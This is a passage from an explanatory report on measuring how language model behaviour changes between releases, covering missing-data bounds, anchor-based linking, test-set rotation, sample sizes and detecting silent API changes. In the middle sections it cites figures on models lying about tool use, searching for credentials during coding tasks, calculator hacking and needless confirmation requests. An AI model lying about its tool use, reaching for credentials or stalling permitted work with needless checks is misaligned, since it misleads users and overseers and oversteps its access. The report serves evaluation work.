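All the methods so far fill in the missing cases by assumption or with new data. Another approach is to find the range of results the missing cases allow. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention bounds of a kind proposed by the economist Charles Manski, which can be calculated with only arithmetic when the outcome is yes or no.

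In the 1,000-input example from the first section, the new version's overall harmful rate was between 0.8% and 20.8%. The old version's rate was 2.2%, so the true change lies between −1.4 and +18.6 points. If the company had also lost the old version's replies to those 200 inputs, the range would be −20.8 to +19.2 points.

These worst-case bounds are valid but nearly useless for rare behaviour. However rare the behaviour is, the range is as wide as the missing share, which here is 20 points, or nine times the old rate. Running more inputs doesn't narrow it. To get the range down to one point, the company would have to be able to rerun 99% of its inputs. For common behaviour, the same bounds can show whether the rate rose or fell. If the old version used a table in 60% of all its replies and the new one does so in 20% of the replies that can be checked, the overall change is between −44 and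 −24 points. Table use has therefore certainly fallen in that traffic.

If the company is confident that the harmful rate on the missing inputs at most tripled, from 3% to 9%, the new version would give at most 18 harmful replies there and 26 overall. This modest assumption lowers the upper limit from +18.6 to +0.4 points, which still allows a small rise. The company can also calculate what rate on the missing inputs would overturn its conclusion. The overall rate has risen only if that rate is now above 7%, and a reader who knows what those inputs are can judge whether that is plausible. In the example, the true rate on the missing inputs was 6%, so the overall rate fell slightly.

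A different kind of bound applies when a release affects which results get recorded. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, by the economist David Lee, deals with Job Corps, a US training programme that researchers had tested by random assignment. They could compare wages only for people with jobs, and the training may have helped some people find jobs, which would mean that the employed people in the two groups were not comparable. Lee's method gets the bounds by trimming the surplus from the group with more recorded results, assuming first that the surplus had the best outcomes and then that it had the worst.

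Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 conversations to each version and asks users to rate the replies. Users rate 500 of the old version's replies, 330 of them (66%) as good. They rate 600 of the new version's replies, 420 of them (70%) as good. Assume that anyone who would have rated the old version would also have rated the new one. Then 100 of the new version's ratings come from users who would not have rated the old one. If all 100 were good, the new version's share of good ratings among the other 500 is 320 out of 500, or 64%. If all 100 were bad, it is 84%. For users who would have rated either version, the change is therefore between −2 and +18 points, whereas worst-case bounds for all the conversations would run from −41 to +49.

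The narrower range applies only to conversations that users would rate under either version. It is also invalid if the new version discourages some people from rating while encouraging others. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* describes a way to tighten Lee's bounds using recorded traits and to relax the requirement that the new version shift everyone's willingness to rate in the same direction. Lee's method doesn't require the special variable that the Heckman correction needs, but it gives a range instead of a single figure.

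### Linking exams through shared questions

In school testing, questions often drop out because pupils would learn the answers if examiners kept setting the same paper. Examiners therefore need to know whether a new paper is harder than the last. They commonly put some of the same questions, called anchors, in both papers. If the two groups of pupils score differently on the anchors, examiners attribute that difference to the pupils and any remaining difference in scores to the papers. Adjusting scores for the difference between papers is called equating.

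A simple version uses the Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, also applies to language models:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

Suppose last year's class scored 70% on paper A and this year's class scored 70% on paper B. Both classes also answered 20 anchor questions, on which last year's class scored 60% and this year's 70%. If students within each class are equally able and questions within each set are equally hard, the difference in ability is the difference in log-odds on the anchors, 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44. Last year's class would then have had log-odds of 0.85 − 0.44 = 0.41 on paper B, or a score of 60%. Paper B is therefore harder than paper A, and this year's class scored 10 points higher on it than last year's class would have.

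Now suppose that five of the anchors had leaked. This year's class got all five right and scored 60% on the other 15, which also averages 70%. The two classes scored the same on the 15 sound anchors, so paper B is no harder than paper A and this year's class is no better than last year's. The whole apparent gain came from the five leaked questions. NAEP's acid rain question, which news coverage made easier, would have had a similar effect if it had been used as an anchor.

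Examiners look for such questions by comparing pupils of similar overall ability from the two groups. If a question is much easier for one group, it has what they call differential item functioning, and they can drop it from the link. Stanford AIMS Lab represents this kind of effect with an extra term for each combination of model and question, which would cover a model that had memorised one answer. The examiners' check works only if most anchors are sound. If all 20 had leaked equally, the class would look more able.

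Anchors also have to be hard enough. In the Rasch model, a question's information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. A question that the tested model gets right half the time provides 0.25. One that it gets right 99% of the time provides about 0.01, so it takes about 25 of these to replace one of the harder questions. Old questions that every new release answers correctly are nearly worthless for linking. Anchors also need the same surroundings in both tests, as the NAEP reading anomaly showed.

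### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI uses the same idea with the roles reversed. Newer models have mastered the benchmarks that old models took, and they now take ones that the old models would have failed. Epoch's Capabilities Index links the benchmarks through models that took several of them. It gives each model one capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope that measures how sharply scores rise with capability.

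Suppose model 1 scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model 2 scores 90%. On a hard benchmark, model 2 scores 20% and model 3 scores 60%. With equal slopes, model 2 is 2.2 units above model 1, and model 3 is 1.8 above model 2. You can then predict the two missing scores, 98% for model 3 on the easy benchmark and about 3% for model 1 on the hard one. Both predictions depend on model 2, the only model that took both benchmarks. If its developer had trained it on the easy benchmark, you would place model 1 too far below the other two.

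The approach assumes that a single ability underlies all the scores, so apart from noise, a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on every other. This is a reasonable approximation for capabilities when models differ greatly, since a much stronger model is usually better at mathematics, coding and science. It is less reliable for neighbouring releases. For example, Llama 3.1 was better than Llama 3 at law, psychology and economics but worse at physics.

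For behavioural traits the assumption often fails. In OpenAI's figures for real use, lying about tools became 3.2 times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and hate 2.2 times as common, while needlessly asking for confirmation fell by 61%. If one underlying tendency to misbehave explained all the rates, and each kind of misbehaviour became more common as that tendency grew, the rates would all have moved in the same direction. An auditor who could test only confirmation requests on both versions and filled in the rest using a one-trait model with equal slopes would have predicted that lying about tools would fall from 65 to about 25 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 207.

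An evaluator who picks the trait after seeing the results can fit a single scale to almost any pair of releases. For example, a trait called "boldness" could account for both more lying about tools and fewer confirmation requests. But the next pair may not follow the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra received less than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in replayed coding tasks, yet more flags for searching for credentials.

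Some evidence suggests that models do differ in a general tendency to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of models on everyday conversations agreed with the ranking from Petri's high-stakes scenarios on 53 of 55 pairs. But most of those pairs were not successive releases of one product, and a scale that separates very different models can still give the wrong direction for the change between two versions. Linking is safer within one narrow behaviour, such as refusals of medical questions, with enough anchor prompts to check that they all move together.

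## How should labs and auditors track behaviour across releases?

Tracking a model over several releases requires more than one kind of input. A fixed set of inputs makes distant releases comparable, but it goes out of date and may leak into training data. A new random sample reflects current use but has no results from earlier releases. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running systems built on language models, therefore recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. A fuller protocol adds a third set that changes gradually, along with steps to keep the comparison fair.

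| Step | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target population first | Picking whichever population gives the best result | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
| Keep a fixed, secret core of inputs | Losing the link to distant releases | The core ages |
| Rotate another part | Leaks and ageing | Fewer inputs shared by distant releases |
| Add a fresh random sample | Old inputs that no longer resemble current use | Access to traffic, privacy checks |
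| Run old and new versions side by side | Changes in servers, settings and tools | Paying for the old version's replies again |
| Repeat some inputs and run a null test | Mistaking randomness for change | Several times as many replies |
| Save the raw replies | Graders and versions that retire | Storage, privacy risk |
| Have old and new graders score the same replies | Mistaking a new grader for a new behaviour | Grading a sample twice |
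| Publish a table of lost inputs | Hidden selection bias | Staff time |

### Setting up the comparison

Evaluators have to specify the unit of the target population, such as messages or users. If 5% of users send half of all messages, they will account for about half of a random sample of messages but only about 5% of a random sample of users. Evaluators should also decide in advance which behaviours to track, how large a change matters and how to combine repeated runs. Sarkar found that two equally defensible rules for combining repeated runs gave different results for four of eight models and changed the study's headline figure by 7 percentage points.

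All three parts of the test set should be random samples from the target population, with known weights if some kinds of input are oversampled. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, stores its fixed test set with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A written test needs several wordings of each question, a variety that real traffic already contains. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, used dated version names and several prompts to compare four GPT models on political questionnaires, and found that the newer ones appeared less left-leaning.

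Labs and auditors should run both versions in the same week and on the same software. Kaplan found that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) shows why a null test is worth running. It reports that code Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change in infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure. Twenty replies on each day would have been much better evidence.

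Evaluators should save each reply with the exact model version, date, settings and tool results. When a grader is replaced, the old and new graders should both score replies from both model versions. Human graders can also re-rate replies from a pair of models that never change, which shows whether their standards have changed.

### How many inputs?

Suppose a lab wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful replies from 1.0% to 1.5%, at the 5% significance level. With one reply per version, Miller's planning formula for the number of inputs becomes

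n = 7.85 × (flip rate − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the change, here 0.005. The answer depends heavily on how many of the old version's failures recur.

| Old failures that recur | Flips to harmful | Flips to harmless | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 0% | 1,600 |
| Half | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Only as many as chance would produce | 1.5% | 1.0% | 7,700 |

In the last case, a paired test needs as many inputs per version as an unpaired one. A small pilot can show which case is closest. The rest of this plan assumes the middle case.

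Missing a real rise may be worse than a false alarm. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 6,300 inputs. If the lab tracks 20 behaviours and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the simplest correction is to test each one at the 0.25% level, which takes about 8,900 inputs.

A lab with plenty of inputs should spend most of its budget on new ones and save repetition for the core, where inputs are scarce. The null test shows how much repetition would help, because a version's reply noise is half the flip rate between two of its runs. If two runs of either version differ on 1.0% of inputs, reply noise makes up about two thirds of the variance. Taking four replies per input would then halve the number of inputs needed, to about 2,350, but double the number of replies per version, to 9,400.

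### How many to rotate?

Suppose the lab releases four versions a year and tests each one on 10,000 inputs: 2,500 in the core, 6,000 in the rotating part and 1,500 in the fresh sample. That many inputs is enough to detect the half-point rise in each of 20 behaviours.

At each release, the lab retires the oldest eighth of the rotating part, 750 inputs, and replaces them with inputs chosen at random from the fresh sample. Over a year of four releases, this replaces half of the rotating part, or 35% of the 8,500 tracked inputs. If another 3% of the remaining inputs become unusable at each release, 2,213 core inputs and 2,656 rotating ones are left from the original set at the end of the year. Those 4,869 inputs are just enough to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% over the year.

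| Rotating part replaced each year | Inputs shared after four releases | Smallest rise the lab would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,525 | 0.40 points |
| Half | 4,869 | 0.49 points |
| All | 2,213 | 0.73 points |

The last column assumes a flip rate of 1.5%. Versions a year apart will probably differ on more inputs than consecutive ones. At a flip rate of 2.5%, a rise over the year would need to be about 0.63 points or more for the plan to detect it.

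The yearly comparison can detect small changes that add up across releases. If harmful replies rise by 0.15 points at each of four releases, each release-to-release comparison has only about a 23% chance of detecting the rise, while the comparison across the whole year has about a 93% chance, or 76% at the higher flip rate. The yearly comparison works best if the lab can still run the year-old version. This is often possible, since most of the retiring versions listed earlier lasted 14 months or more, but the lab has to run the old version before its shutdown date.

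Chat replies are cheap to collect. If both versions answer each core input four times and every other input once, the lab collects 35,000 replies per release. At 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per reply, priced at $3 and $12 per million, they cost $630. The old version's four runs on the core inputs also serve as the null test. Grading may cost about the same, and people would need 25 hours to check 500 of the grades at three minutes each. Long agent tasks can cost hundreds of times more per input, so a lab may be able to afford only a few hundred of them and would miss small changes.

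### Reporting the result

Suppose the lab can score 9,700 of its 10,000 inputs on both versions. It has saved the old version's replies to the other 300.

| Reason for loss | Inputs | Harmful, old version |
|---|---|---|
| Users deleted the conversation text | 140 | 4 |
| New version rejects a setting | 90 | 1 |
| A tool no longer exists | 70 | 4 |
| All | 300 | 9 |

Requests that a safety classifier blocks do not belong in this table, because a block is an outcome. *RADE* proposes reporting the share of inputs on which the type of outcome changes, such as from answering to refusing. As the paper notes, this measure cannot detect changes in an answer's content, so evaluators have to score that too.

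The main results might look like this.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmless to harmful | 95 inputs |
| Harmful to harmless | 47 inputs |
| Within-input change, common set | +0.49 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.74) |
| Within-input change, all 10,000 inputs | between +0.39 and +3.39 points |
| Old version on the original sample | 1.06% harmful |
| New version on next month's random sample | 1.90% harmful |
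| Composition change | about +0.35 points |

The fourth row is the worst-case range from the survey section. Only 3% of inputs are missing, so there is a rise even under the most favourable assumption about them, and the lower end of the range stays above zero after allowing for sampling error. The composition figure is the total rise of 0.84 points minus 0.49, so it assumes that the missing inputs changed as much as the rest.

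Labs and auditors should also report results for the core, the rotating part and the fresh sample separately. If the new version does better than the old one on the core but not on the fresh sample, the core may have leaked, or people may now be asking for different things. The exposure check described earlier helps distinguish these two explanations.

### Who can do which parts

A lab with traffic logs can run the whole protocol and add deployment simulation before each release. But it also chooses the inputs, the graders and what to publish, and it has an interest in the result.

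An auditor with deep access can take over those choices by keeping the secret core, drawing the random sample from the lab's logs and choosing the graders, and can check the table of losses against the original records. With access to versions without the usual safeguards, the auditor can also tell whether an improvement came from the model or from its filters. If harmful replies have fallen in the product but not in the underlying model, the improvement came from the filters and would not hold for a customer who gets around them.

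Outsiders who have only the public interface cannot draw a random sample of current use, but they can use public conversations as a rough substitute. Sheahan and Carroll found that replaying WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, but errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of behaviour closest to agents' work than for the rest. Small fixed tests are even cheaper. Parikh's chat tests cost a median of three cents per model, so running one every day would cost about $11 a year.

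### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders also need to know when to test, since a company can change a model without announcing it. To detect such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Some interfaces also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the token itself. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they average each token's log-probability over several requests and measure how much the averages differ between two periods. They then shuffle the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large.

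In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods that were less accurate overall. The researchers followed 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one company) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the companies they asked about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so outsiders don't know how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the method missed.

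Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get by without them by using "border inputs", on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by g, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is

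1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can make one of two tied tokens almost disappear from its outputs. When the two tokens have equal logits, each appears half the time. If an update moves the gap between their logits to 0.01, the leading token's probability rises only to 50.25% at temperature 1, which nobody would notice, but to 99.995% at temperature 0.001.

The researchers find border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different first tokens. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and later collect three new replies to each. If each input has two equally likely first tokens, an unchanged model will give the same token in all three new replies a quarter of the time for one input, but for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

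Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints for 23 days detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

Neither method suits every leading model. The researchers left out expensive endpoints, and the second method fails when the interface hides the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. The second method also needs a low temperature, which recent Claude models do not accept. Labs and auditors can still repeat a small behavioural test on those models, but it is less sensitive.

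A reseller might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be very unlikely from the advertised model, because an honest change of settings tends to shift all replies together. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many requests an audit needs, and can then estimate the share sent to a known substitute.

An alarm can't show what changed or whether the change matters, so it is best used to trigger the full same-input comparison and to confirm that an "old version" is still the one the evaluator originally tested. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable, but that companies should always disclose them so users can check their own applications.

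### Agents that search for differences

Testing a fixed list of behaviours cannot reveal changes outside that list. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that look for such changes by writing their own prompts. An agent can request up to five replies to a prompt from each of two models, guess how the models differ, and test the guess with new prompts, for at most ten rounds. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

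The agent ran 50 times on each pair of models. When someone asked for help with serious violence or weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to its refusal, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the request mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names. An evaluator with a standard list of safety behaviours would probably have missed both differences.

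As a null test, the researchers gave the agent two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. They also planted differences, such as replying in French to short prompts. The agent was better at finding the behaviour than at working out what triggered it. For subtle changes, such as replies 10% longer than usual, comparing two models nearly always worked better than examining one.

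The agent failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. It found several differences from the original model that seemed real, including shorter replies and less formatting, but it never found the assumption about gender. Large side effects can evidently draw the search away from a more important change, so a search that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence that the model has no alarming changes.

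The agent's prompts are also not a random sample, so although the agent can discover that a behaviour exists, evaluators then have to measure how common it is on new inputs from the target population. Otherwise they would overestimate the most striking of the 50 findings because of regression to the mean.

### What the rules require

The EU's most detailed rules on repeat testing are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk" and focuses on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It usually wouldn't cover a change in flattery or unnecessary refusals.

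Signatories must run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. They must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market. If they later make a deliberate change that materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, they must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also update their report to the EU's AI Office every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model already assessed. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, similarly sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

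These rules ensure that companies test again, but not that the results are comparable. Companies must compare scores "across the model versions" in their report to the AI Office, but in the Code that phrase mainly refers to variants of one model, such as those with different tools or safeguards. Companies don't have to report flips or a table of lost inputs, only at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of outputs, five samples would include it only about 5% of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more samples.

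Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This list for testing after release does not include the version that the new one replaced. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, summarises further provisions under which evaluators can get access to a model's internal activity. The records that companies must keep for ten years include descriptions of their evaluations and results, but not raw replies or a working copy of the old model. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights goes further, but it does not cover keeping the models running.

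A small but useful change would be to keep the previous version available to auditors for a fixed period after each release, such as three months, and to keep the raw replies for as long as the test results.

### Secrecy, privacy and training to the test

If the core is secret, outsiders can't see the questions, so they can't reproduce the results. An auditor can partly address this by publishing the core's hash at the start, which proves later that nobody altered it, and by publishing rotating inputs as they retire. A second auditor could also rerun the core in confidence. Real conversations would still have to stay private, so the second auditor would be the only check on results from those.

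A private test also becomes less secret the first time it is run, because the developer's servers receive every prompt. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories may not train on independent evaluators' test inputs or outputs without express permission, but the Code doesn't extend this protection to ordinary customers who run private tests. Rotating the test prompts limits the damage in both cases.

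The privacy objection is strongest against having evaluators keep raw replies, because people who delete a conversation reasonably expect it to disappear. A lab can limit its samples to users who have agreed to this use, though the results then apply only to those users. It can also run an auditor's graders on its own servers and hand over only the counts. When it has to delete a conversation, it can keep the scores and record the deletion.

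The hardest objection to answer is that developers will train on whatever auditors track. Such training is often the purpose of tracking, but the model may improve only on the tested phrasing, as with "right?" and "maybe?". Keeping the inputs secret does not prevent this if everyone knows the behaviour and the usual way of testing it. The fresh sample offers some protection because it includes users' phrasings that no test designer chose. An agent that searches for differences can also look for the same fault in unfamiliar forms.

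Cost is a weaker objection for chat than for agents. A lab might hope to save money by testing only the inputs most likely to go wrong, but Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts which inputs those are across tasks. For agents, it is better to track a few serious behaviours on a few hundred random tasks, and to state how large a change the test could have missed, than to switch to thousands of cheap chat prompts.
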